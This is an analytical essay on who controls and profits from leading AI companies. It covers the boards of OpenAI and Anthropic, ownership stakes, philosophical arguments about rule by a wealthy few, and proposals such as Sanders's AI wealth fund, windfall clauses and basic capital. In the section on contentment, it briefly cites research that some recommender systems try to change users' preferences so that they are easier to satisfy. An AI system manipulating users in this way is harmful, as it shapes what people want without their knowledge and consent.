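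The separation between the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board is weak in practice because nearly the same people sat on both when OpenAI restructured. In 2026 the foundation announced the appointment of David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards at once. Directors are unlikely to supervise themselves strictly. Shareholders cannot vote out a charity's board, so much of the outside supervision falls to state attorneys general.

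Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders can choose the other three through their special share. The trust is a separate body with room for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 its members included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Zinner reports that trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

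In principle, Anthropic's trustees, a few people who choose their own successors, can outvote both the founders and the investors. If they used that power, Anthropic would be an oligarchy but not a plutocracy, since the trustees' position does not rest on wealth. It would still not be democratic, because the public does not vote on who the trustees are.

A legal right to remove someone gives little control if the company cannot run afterwards. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. The threat worked because OpenAI needed them. If AI did most of the research, a board could dismiss a popular executive more easily, but an executive could also ignore employees who objected to an order.

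### Who profits

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, Zinner reports. Together they have a claim on 28 percent of the profits but no general votes, because Anthropic gives its business partners non-voting shares. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of these shares when Anthropic listed. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing power, directly or through partners, so they profit from its spending as well as its success. Their supply contracts may give them more influence than their shares do, though Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

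Each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion at Anthropic's stated offer price of $83, before any donations. The company has put about 5 percent of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund and sold about 6 percent to the public. Roughly half the company therefore belongs to staff, investment funds and other early investors.

After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its foundation held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and staff and other investors the rest. In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing but had not decided on a date, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

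Pension savers had a stake in AI before these listings, because index funds own Amazon and Google. Amazon marked up its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But if AI shares are distributed like other publicly traded shares, the bottom half of American households get only about 1% of American shareholders' gains.

Foreign states own shares in AI companies through their investment funds. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both took part in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. Such stakes bring income but little control, and the American restrictions of June 2026 applied to Singaporeans and Qataris as they did to all other foreigners.

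### Telling a lasting concentration from a passing lead

A change in which company has the best model is weak evidence about concentration, because the same three companies can keep trading places. A newcomer joining them without the backing of a company that owns chips would be stronger evidence that concentration is falling. The rising share of the five largest chip owners suggests that it is increasing, though seven quarters is a short period for projecting a trend.

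The capability gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the speed of progress as well as the lag in months, so it can grow even if the lag stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of task they can handle. It puts open models 4.4 months behind and finds that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If closed models' task length began doubling every two months and open models stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would be about 4.6.

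Evidence is mixed on whether open models are catching up. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, and at that pace they would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that their lag on its broader index had widened slightly since October 2025. A lag that kept widening while progress sped up would be strong evidence of lasting concentration, especially if companies also began keeping their best models private for longer.

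Control of a company can outlast its lead in the market, so the terms on which special voting rights expire also matter. The special share held by Anthropic's founders disappears if the group that holds it includes fewer than three of them for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shareholders. The trust's right to elect most of Anthropic's board has no end date. At SpaceX, Musk can choose most of the directors for as long as he holds most of the votes attached to the ten-vote shares, regardless of how the company performs.

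## Would rule by a few be wrong if everyone were well off?

Suppose the few people who control the leading AI companies come to govern a country, and govern it well. Machines do nearly all the work. Everyone else is healthy, rich and free to live as they please, but they have no say in the laws and no way to remove their rulers.

People usually complain that oligarchs underpay them or send them to war, but nobody in this society has such a complaint. If something is still wrong with the society, it must be the oligarchs' power itself. Philosophers disagree about whether power can be wrong when it harms nobody.

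### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that economic equality has no moral importance of its own. In his view, each person should have enough, and if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt’s “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?*, explains that having enough means being reasonably content, whatever other people have. By this standard, the oligarchs do not wrong anyone by having their fortunes.

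But Frankfurt was writing about money, not political power. The New Rambler's *Why Equality Matters*, a review of his work, points out that he does not deny that economic equality can be a useful means to other ends. He could therefore object to great fortunes that gave their owners control of the state. Defending the oligarchs also requires the premise that people who have enough money need no political influence.

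Contentment is also poor evidence when rulers can shape it. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes, including what they want. He cites research suggesting that some recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online, will try to change users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. If the oligarchs ran such systems, a survey might find everyone content without showing whether the systems had changed what people wanted.

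### Judging rulers by their results

A more direct defence of the oligarchs is that only the results of political power matter. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, holds that a society should have whichever form of government would have the best consequences, judged impartially. He imagines five strangers roped together on a steep mountain. Three are experienced climbers, and the two beginners ask for an equal vote on the route. Arneson thinks they have no right to one, because nobody has a right to take part in a decision if doing so would make the decision worse and seriously harm others. He thinks the same holds if the danger is milder, and even if the descent lasts a lifetime.

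He thinks experts have no right to rule either. They might pass better laws and still leave people worse off, for example if citizens are less willing to cooperate when they can't vote.

Arneson also describes a one-party state committed to the principles of John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice. The party would protect free speech and fair trials, open good jobs to everyone with the talent and ambition for them, and run the economy for the benefit of the worst off. Citizens could petition the party but not vote it out. Arneson himself supports democracy because he expects it to have better results, but he thinks a government could in principle be both undemocratic and liberal.

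This standard is harder for the AI owners to meet than it looks. They would have to govern better than a democracy that had the same machines, and such a democracy could also make everyone healthy and rich.

Results also include what happens after the good rulers die or change. Let p be the chance in any year that good rulers turn bad or give way to bad successors, and q the chance in any year that people replace bad rulers with good ones. In the long run, the share of time that people spend under bad rule is:

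b = p / (p + q)

Suppose elected governments have a 5 percent chance of going bad each year, and voters have an even chance each year of removing a bad one. In the long run, people live under bad rule about 9 percent of the time. Now suppose oligarchs have only a 1 percent chance of going bad each year, but nobody can remove them. Their rule eventually turns bad and stays bad. Over the first 50 years, people could expect about 11 bad years under the oligarchs and between 4 and 5 under elected governments. The oligarchs would do better over that period only if their chance of going bad were below about 1 in 270 a year.

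These numbers are invented, but they show that someone who cares only about results has a strong reason to want rulers who can be removed. Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, similarly defends democracy as the least dangerous system because it disperses power. Arneson himself says that a regime able to survive only through unjust repression should give way to another. If the regime had an automated army, nobody might be able to force it to give way.

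### Rule by the competent, with AI advice

Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable epistocracy. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) defends a moderate version in which only people who can demonstrate some competence may vote. He starts with juries, arguing that if jurors ignore the evidence, or convict a man because he is a Muslim, the government should not enforce their verdict, even if he happens to be guilty. Like verdicts, elections impose momentous decisions on people by force. Each of n voters holds 1/n of the voting power over everyone else, and Brennan asks what entitles an ignorant voter to even that much. He admits that restricting the vote would also be unjust, because reasonable people could object to it, but he thinks it less unjust than letting everyone vote.

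AI could make this argument more tempting. If AI systems understood economics and medicine better than any person, rulers who took their advice might govern far more competently than any electorate. Lazar and Pascal worry that people would let such systems make and enforce rules, and then let them choose society's priorities, simply because the systems did the work so well.

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, calls the inference that whoever knows best should rule the "expert/boss fallacy". In Cato Unbound (2006) he asked the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks expertise could justify authority only if the claim to expertise were generally acceptable, not counting people who are crazy or vicious. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason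 than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy from the start.

In a 2011 comment at Econlib, Brennan wrote that he does not claim expertise entitles anyone to rule, only that incompetence is a reason to withhold power. This avoids the fallacy but does little to justify rule by the AI owners, because removing incompetent voters would still leave every competent citizen with a vote, and there could be millions of them.

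Ordinary citizens could also take AI advice. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) compares epistocracy with adults' authority over children. He suggests that such authority requires both a gap in competence and that the person under it fall below some minimum, because nobody may run a competent adult's life just because they could run it better. If AI advice raised voters above that minimum, the rulers could not justify excluding them on the grounds that their own advice was even better.

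In any case, owning an expert AI would not make someone an expert, just as buying a hospital does not make someone a surgeon. If an AI system's judgment really is best, that is a reason to listen to it, whoever owns it, but not a reason to let its owners rule.

Being good at reaching goals is also different from being good at choosing them. An AI system's record could show that it forecasts unemployment well, but not how much unemployment is worth accepting to reduce inflation. Arneson says nobody has any idea how to construct a neutral test of moral competence. Kogelmann's *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) similarly argues that an exam cannot test whether people are motivated to vote morally.

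AI's competence therefore does not answer Estlund's question, though it is a good reason to consult AI. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a defensible kind of epistocracy. Voters could likewise elect governments that rely on AI and vote them out if they disliked the results. The hardest case for defenders of democracy would be if voters kept rejecting advice they needed to avoid a catastrophe. Estlund does not dismiss that possibility. He says defenders of democracy have to answer the argument from a large gap in competence, and that showing democracy to be fair may not be enough.

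### Kind masters and powerful protectors

Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of the republican idea of freedom, would say that the oligarchs' subjects are not free. In his view, one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in the other's choices and the other does not control that power. A slave with a kind master can do as he likes only as long as the master allows it.

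Arneson tests this with a troll who lives under a bridge and could stop anyone from crossing, though everyone knows that it never will. The travellers are dominated under Pettit's definition. Yet Pettit also says that free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, and the travellers can do that with the troll. Arneson has found a real tension in the theory, but his example depends on certainty about what the troll will do, and nobody could be that certain about a group of oligarchs, their heirs and every AI system they might later build.

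Lazar avoids the puzzle by objecting to the risk of wrongful interference rather than its mere possibility, which he thinks nobody can or should eliminate. On this view, a more reliable master threatens liberty less. The oligarchs might even build AI that prevented them from interfering with anyone. That would reduce their power over their subjects, but if nobody could change the AI, the subjects would be stuck with its rules too.

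A democratic state can also interfere with any of its citizens, and no citizen controls it alone. If freedom required each person to control whoever could interfere with them, no state would be compatible with freedom, yet without a state people would be at the mercy of stronger neighbours. Pettit replies that a state does not dominate people who share control of it and can effectively contest its decisions. Estlund instead accepts that democracy subjects people to one another, but argues that it is distinctive because the subjection is symmetrical, so nobody has a legal power over others that those others lack over them.

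But votes alone do not make a state safe. Arneson imagines a mid-twentieth-century Northern Ireland where a stable Protestant majority passes laws to subordinate Catholics, even though all Catholics can vote. Non-domination is therefore compatible with a powerful protector only if people who keep losing elections can challenge the winners through courts or other means.

Arneson argues that if nothing else could stop people from abusing each other, someone who cares about domination should accept a well-behaved but unaccountable state as the lesser evil. The AI owners could use this defence during a real emergency, but hardly in a peaceful, prosperous society, unless they could show that the peace depended on their rule.

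### Standing as equals

Niko Kolodny objects to hierarchy itself. In his account, people are not social equals when some have more power or authority than others, or when some receive more of a kind of respect that everyone deserves. Such inequality is less bad if people can leave the relationship or have equal influence over its terms, but the oligarchs' subjects can't leave and don't have equal influence.

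Elizabeth Anderson goes further and argues that justice requires everyone to be able to take part fully in a democratic society. By her standard, people ruled by a few lack something that no income could replace. But she includes democracy in her definition of equality, so her view is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that people need votes to be equals.

Arneson imagines a single ruler who enforces equality among everyone else. In a country of 10 million people, only one pair of people in every 5 million would be unequal. This figure understates the ruler's importance, because he also sets the terms on which everyone else deals with each other. Still, the example shows that undemocratic rule could in principle leave most relationships more equal than an unjust democracy would.

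Arneson notes that Kolodny's view requires only that people have equal influence, so it would be satisfied if everyone had none and no citizen controlled the outcome. Oddly, the view might therefore also be satisfied by a society in which an AI system made every law and nobody controlled the system. Lazar can explain what would be wrong with such a society by appealing to a separate value, collective self-determination, which means that people jointly shape the terms on which they live.

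Thomas Christiano argues that giving citizens an equal say lets them see that the political system gives everyone's interests equal regard. The oligarchs might sincerely weigh everyone's interests equally, but they alone would decide what those interests were and how to weigh them. Large payments would not settle whether they had done so fairly. An open record of how their AI weighed each interest would help, but people would still disagree about whether the weights were right.

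All these arguments also count against elected officials to some extent. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) argues that equality gives good reason to prefer representative government to oligarchy, but that representative government also raises problems of equality because officials have wide discretion between elections. The difference between the two systems is one of degree and depends heavily on whether voters can remove officials.

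### Rawls on political liberty and property

Rawls thought people should have the fair value of their political liberties, not merely the legal right to use them. He meant that people with equal political talent and ambition should have the same prospects of holding office and influencing politics, whatever class they were born into. He did not require this for other liberties. If a rich congregation builds a bigger church, its neighbours can still worship, but a candidate who buys most of the advertising makes it harder for voters to hear anyone else.

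In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls concluded that welfare-state capitalism fails to secure this fair value. It guarantees a decent minimum but lets a small class own most productive property, and he expected that class to control the economy and, indirectly, much of political life. The society ruled by AI owners is an extreme case of this arrangement, with a very high minimum and very few owners. The studies that found unequal influence in Germany, the Netherlands and Norway are consistent with his expectation, although critics dispute the methods of some.

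Rawls thought a property-owning democracy might do better. It would spread capital and education widely from the start, so that people began with assets and skills of their own, instead of topping up the incomes of those who ended up with little. He took the term from the economist James Meade, who was already worrying in 1964 that automation would send most income to a few owners. (Rawls thought a democratic form of socialism might also be just.)

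Full automation would weaken this remedy. Much of what Rawls wanted to spread was skill, and skills would no longer earn much if machines did the work. The remedy would then depend almost entirely on spreading assets, and an asset can pay its owner an income without giving them a vote.

### Power that works through software

The oligarchs leave their subjects alone, but that could mean either that the subjects are free or that they cannot disobey. Lazar imagines a place called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives online and software makes it impossible to break the rules. Nobody can steal or send a forbidden message, so the rulers never punish anyone and don't need to announce the rules. People might feel entirely free because they never discover which options the designers have removed.

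Lazar argues that the designers are still governing, and that any governing power must be justified in three ways: by what it is for, how it is used, and who holds it. Good results meet only the first requirement. He thinks the board that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions often reaches reasonable conclusions by careful procedures, but lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally and the people subject to it never authorised it. He makes an exception for grave emergencies, which he says should be rare.

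Jørgensen (2023), commenting on these lectures in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, agrees that choosing how to design such software is a form of governance. In this sense, a company governs its users when it trains a chatbot to refuse some requests, even if the refusals are sensible.

Lazar does not want to abolish this power, since software can also protect people from each other. He worries more about losing what he calls an accidental virtue of law. Most laws work only if people know them and choose to obey, so rulers have to publish them, and people can criticise or openly disobey them. Software works even if people don't know its rules or consent to them. Its designers would have to give people ways to resist it, and rulers who wanted to stay in power would have little reason to allow that.

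Pre-Emptopolis is deliberately extreme, and Lazar doubts that anyone could build it with existing technology or its likely extensions. But even imperfect software of this kind would make it harder for people to know they had reason to oppose their rulers, and harder to organise against them.

### Three tests for any proposed design

The case for rule by a few is strongest on what people would have. It is much weaker on whether people could keep it, and it barely covers what standing they would have. A proposal for governing an automated society therefore needs to cover all three questions separately.

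Does it equalise income? Frankfurt would ask only that everyone have enough, but large gaps still matter if money buys influence.

Does it equalise influence? Rawls's standard is the most useful here: two people with the same political ability and ambition should have the same chance of affecting a decision, whatever they own. Equal votes are not sufficient. Estlund points out that people who stand outside the reach of the law can have one vote each and still hold power over everyone whom the law binds. An AI owner whose systems no court could inspect might be in that position. (Whether digital minds should count among the equals is a further question.)

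Even if everyone is well off, whether rule by a few is wrong depends partly on whether the people governed can undo it. A legal right to undo it means little if they need the rulers' permission or machines to exercise that right.

| Arrangement | Equalises income? | Equalises influence? | Can the governed undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI owners rule and everyone is rich | No, but everyone has enough | No | No |
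| Arneson's one-party state | Partly | No | Only if the party lets them |
| An AI system that nobody controls makes the laws | Depends on the laws | Yes, at zero | No |
| Welfare-state capitalism | Partly | No | Yes in law, though the wealthy have more say |
| Property-owning democracy | More than welfare-state capitalism | More than welfare-state capitalism | Yes, while officials honour elections |

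The tests can conflict. A constitution that makes equal shares hard to abolish protects them from a wealthy minority, but it also makes it hard for a later majority to adopt a better arrangement. A constitution could also protect the wealthy in the same way, by making large fortunes hard to tax. The third test therefore has to cover who can undo an arrangement as well as how easily, because if only the rulers can undo it, the people have to live with whatever the rulers decide to keep.

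## Can shared ownership spread power as well as income?

People who want the public to own part of the AI industry disagree about whether the public should have control rights as well as income rights. Some would pay everyone an income and leave decisions to the companies' managers, while others would send public representatives to shareholders' meetings. Their schemes also differ in who could later undo them.

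### Sanders's plan to take half of each large AI company

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public both income and votes. Large AI companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, a pool of assets that a government holds for its citizens. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by the senator's office, bases its $7 trillion estimate on current share prices.

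The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. At $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. People would probably receive less in cash, because the bill would let the government spend the money on health care, education and housing as well as direct payments, according to its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

The companies may also be unable to pay that much. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares, and that Sanders expects the money to come from the companies' dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is roughly what all the companies in the S&P 500 pay. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit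 yet.

Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate them from a list Congress supplies, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. One would represent labour, and others would be experts in AI safety or in managing large funds. With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could block any proposal that needs a majority, and they would need only a few other shareholders to agree to pass their own.

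The fund's voting power depends on the kind of shares it receives. Suppose Meta's AI business kept Meta's present share structure and paid the tax entirely in ordinary one-vote shares. The fund would own half the business but have only 32 percent of the votes, while Mark Zuckerberg would keep 41 percent. The bill therefore requires companies to hand over each kind of share in proportion, which would give the fund half the votes and leave Zuckerberg with about 30 percent. This rule works less well at Anthropic, where trustees elect most of the directors and the founders hold their majority through a single special share.

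Sanders objects that fewer than a dozen oligarchs are deciding the future of AI, but his bill could let four commissioners decide how to vote half the shares of every large AI company in America. Elected politicians would at least choose the commissioners, but they would protect the public from a president only if they could defy one without losing their jobs. In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which, like the proposed commission, limits how many members one party may have. A president who could dismiss the AI commissioners as easily would gain influence over all the leading developers at once.

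The tax could also discourage new companies. It applies to any company whose yearly receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics reach $200 million. If a company worth $4 billion grew from $199 million in these sales to $200 million, its founder would lose half of it. The founder might prefer to keep sales below the threshold or sell the company to a foreign buyer. A one-time tax on companies that already exist would do less harm, because it cannot discourage investments that people have already made. But investors might not believe it would happen only once.

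In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders justifies the tax by pointing out that companies trained their models on humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. This is a reasonable argument for sharing the gains, but it does not explain why the public should get half, or why only Americans should get it when people all over the world wrote the training data. If everyone in the world shared the $350 billion, each person would receive about $43 a year.

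Passing the bill would be very hard. Opponents of California's Proposition 40 spent about 0.4 percent of what the measure would have cost billionaires, and voters rejected it. At the same rate, opponents of a $7 trillion tax would spend about $26 billion, more than the roughly $16 billion that all candidates and groups spent on the 2024 federal elections. Sanders told reporters that the companies' ability to spend against their opponents was already hindering his talks with AI executives.

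### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a much smaller stake. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Sam Altman had suggested 5 percent and wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's. None of the other developers had said they would. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1 to 5 percent and describes the shares as a donation.

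At OpenAI's March valuation of about $850 billion, a 5 percent stake is worth about $42.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5 percent of that each year, every American would get about $6. Even if all the companies covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 percent, the payment would be only about $100.

The government already takes a larger share of corporate profits through tax than a 5 percent stake would give it. On $100 billion of taxable profit, the 21 percent federal corporate tax raises $21 billion. A shareholder with 5 percent of the company has a claim on just under $4 billion of the remaining $79 billion. Congress could raise that extra $4 billion by increasing the tax rate to about 25 percent, without the government owning any shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes the AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston, who favors taxation: "JUST. TAX. THEM."

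Unlike a tax on profits, a stake can gain value for the public while a company is still losing money. The public could own part of a company that will not pay much tax for ten years. But shares given to the government bring the public no power unless someone votes them on its behalf, and the talks had not gone far enough to settle whether anyone would.

OpenAI's motives may be mixed. Investors told Axios that the idea looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. The report came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A self-interested offer could still benefit the public, but its terms would need more scrutiny.

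Anthropic has supported the principle but has not publicly offered shares to the government. It has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced demand for labour, many people would probably need long-term income support. He suggested paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a government stake.

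### The Trump administration as a shareholder

The US government has become a shareholder in companies without setting up a public fund to hold its stakes. In *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, Roytburg (2026) counted 30 deals worth about $26.7 billion by July and found them hard to trace. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the government held stakes in 41 companies by December 1.

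The best-known stake is the 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel that the US government took in August 2025, in return for grants it had promised under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip factories. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, though other chip companies' shares rose too. Bloomberg Government's *Hassett Likens US Company Stakes to Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2025) reports that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the government's stakes carry no votes and compared them to Norway's wealth fund.

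But a government can influence a company without votes. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes Intel board papers that came out in a shareholder lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer had told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the board learned that refusing would have consequences. The record is incomplete because Intel has kept the full notes of the meeting under seal, but the papers suggest that the government got its shares because it already had power over Intel.

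Trump has since talked about taking a stake in Nvidia, and Primack cites a Semafor report in which senior White House officials said people should take the comments seriously. None of this gives ordinary Americans a dividend or a say, though Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", and Axios reported that shares from AI companies might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts that the government opens for children.

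Governments can sell stakes more easily than they can repeal a popular benefit. Daily Wire reports that the US government owned 60.8 percent of General Motors after the financial crisis and had sold all its shares by December 2013, at a loss of $10.5 billion. A new government can also keep the shares and use them differently. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already considering how such stakes could serve their own goals after 2028.

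### What has lasted in Alaska and Norway

Both Sanders and OpenAI point to Alaska. Its voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment in 1976 to save part of the state's oil money. The state has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982, and the fund now has more than $89 billion.

The constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. For decades politicians were afraid to reduce either. When they asked voters in 1999 whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83 percent said no. But oil revenue collapsed in the mid-2010s, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Legislators have since set the dividend according to what they think the state can afford.

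In 2025 each eligible Alaskan received $1,000. Five percent of $89 billion would have been about $6,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. If Congress divided Sanders's 5 percent in the same way, each American would get about $170 a year in cash and the rest in public services. Alaska's example shows how a payment that people think of as their own can become part of the ordinary budget. That might be a good use of the money, since Alaskans also benefit from schools and roads and pay no state income tax.

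Norway's fund has lasted without making direct payments to citizens. It is worth more than $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule of spending, on average, only the fund's expected return, which they put at 4 percent a year until 2017 and 3 percent since then. Parliament could change the rule by an ordinary vote. The rule has survived mainly because the large parties agree on it and voters would notice if they broke it.

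Norway's fund invests only abroad, so the country's government does not regulate the companies whose shares the fund owns. An American AI fund would lack that protection against conflicts of interest. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies differ greatly from the industries that usually pay for such funds. The state owns oil before anyone pumps it and can invest the proceeds in thousands of unrelated companies. Sanders's fund would have to keep its shares in one industry, however badly it did.

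Norway's experience also shows how little influence a small shareholder has. Its sovereign wealth fund owned about 1 percent of Tesla in November 2025, when it voted against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk. Shareholders approved the package with more than three-quarters of the vote.

### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's remedy would reach large fortunes from every industry. They want a high, progressive, global tax on capital, with particularly heavy taxes on large inheritances. People often leave money behind only because they died sooner than they expected, so a tax on inheritances should do less to discourage saving than a tax on the living.

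The tax would slow growth. In a fully automated economy, capital grows when owners reinvest their income. If the government gives the revenue to other people, the growth rate, ignoring machines that wear out, is:

g = r[s(1 − τ) + uτ]

In this formula, r is the return on capital, τ is the tax rate on that return, s is the share of after-tax income that owners reinvest, and u is the share that recipients reinvest. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year, owners reinvest 60 percent of their income and recipients reinvest 20 percent. Without a tax, the economy grows 12 percent a year and is 30 times larger after 30 years. With a 50 percent tax, it grows 8 percent a year and is 10 times larger.

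People who own nothing would still be much better off with the tax. If wages are negligible, they would receive nothing from the larger, untaxed economy. With the tax, after 30 years they would receive half of all capital income, an amount five times the total capital income at the start. The part they reinvest would also make them owners.

Trammell and Patel care about that last effect. They argue that only spreading capital itself would keep control of production dispersed. If people wanted only equal incomes, the state could own all capital and share the proceeds. Their argument is close to Rawls's reason for preferring a property-owning democracy to a welfare state.

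Evasion is the larger problem. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years at a return of 5 percent, or about seven months at a return of 100 percent. Robot factories would also need no skilled workers nearby, so owners could build them almost anywhere, perhaps in international waters or in space.

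Today the rest of the world can put pressure on tax havens because they are small, but they might not stay small. If a haven started with 1 percent of the world's capital, and its capital grew 60 percent a year while everyone else's grew 30 percent, it would have more than half of the total after about 22 years. Other countries would then struggle to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, though they call this hope tenuous.

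### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is an AI company's advance promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute developed the idea in a 2020 report. A company might agree because the promise costs little if a windfall is unlikely, and because it earns goodwill now.

The payments would rise with the company's profits as a share of world output. Suppose a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent on profits above that. If world output were $100 trillion and the company earned $2 trillion, it would owe $9 billion on the middle part and $200 billion on the top part. Shared among 8 billion people, the total of $209 billion would be about $26 each.

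The clause would raise no money if competition kept each company's profits low. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, each leading AI company's profit is only about 0.015 percent of world output, so none would owe anything, even if the owners of chips and power stations had become extremely rich.

Someone also has to enforce the promise to share the windfall. A court could enforce it if the company had signed a binding contract and still obeyed courts. But a company powerful enough to ignore courts could keep the money, and its windfall would matter most. Even if the company paid, the clause would give the recipients no votes.

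### Open Global Investment

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different model called Open Global Investment. Private companies would develop AGI under rules set by their home government, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in those companies. The model relies on company law and stock markets that already work. Foreign countries that owned part of a project would also have less reason to sabotage it or race against it.

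Under this model, people with more money have more influence. If AI shares were distributed like other publicly traded shares in America and each carried one vote, the average household in the top 1 percent would have 2,700 times as many votes as the average household in the bottom half. The gap would be larger worldwide.

Real companies may give outside investors even less influence. At SpaceX and Anthropic, someone who bought every share on the open market would still not control the company. Share prices also reflect the profits that investors expect, so new buyers make unusual gains only if the company does better than expected.

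Owning shares would not guarantee foreigners access to AI, as Singapore and Qatar found in June 2026. A home government that can cut off a company's foreign users could presumably stop payments to its foreign shareholders too.

### Basic income, basic capital and basic compute

A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum, whether or not they work. Basic capital gives each person assets that produce an income. At a 5 percent return, an income of $20,000 a year requires $400,000 in assets. Providing that for every American would take $136 trillion, about three-quarters of everything American households own. A basic income of the same size would cost $6.8 trillion a year, more than a fifth of the country's output. Both would become much easier to afford if AI made the economy many times larger.

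People with their own capital have some protection from politicians. A government can cut a basic income in its next budget, as Alaska did with its dividend, but to cut people's capital it would have to take their property. However, people can sell what they own. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply for cash, and within a few years managers and financiers controlled much of Russian industry, partly through later deals with the government.

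A rule against selling would prevent this. Trammell and Patel suggest that a fully automated society might need to limit how fast people can spend their capital, because someone who lost it could never earn it back. People with such accounts would be more secure but would have less control over what they owned. They might not have votes either, since an index fund's manager usually votes the shares in it.

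Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that people might instead receive a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. If everyone on Earth had shared the world's AI chips equally at the end of 2025, each person would have had the equivalent of about 3.6 minutes a day on an Nvidia H100, with about 400 people to a chip. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that time would be worth about $44 a year, and most people would probably sell it to companies that could make better use of it. Computing power would give people more independence if they could use it to run an open-weight model that nobody else could alter or switch off.

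| Scheme | Who gets the income | Who casts the votes | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Americans, as payments and services | Seven commissioners | Congress and the president |
| OpenAI's offer | Americans, through a fund or accounts | Undecided | Depends on the law that sets it up |
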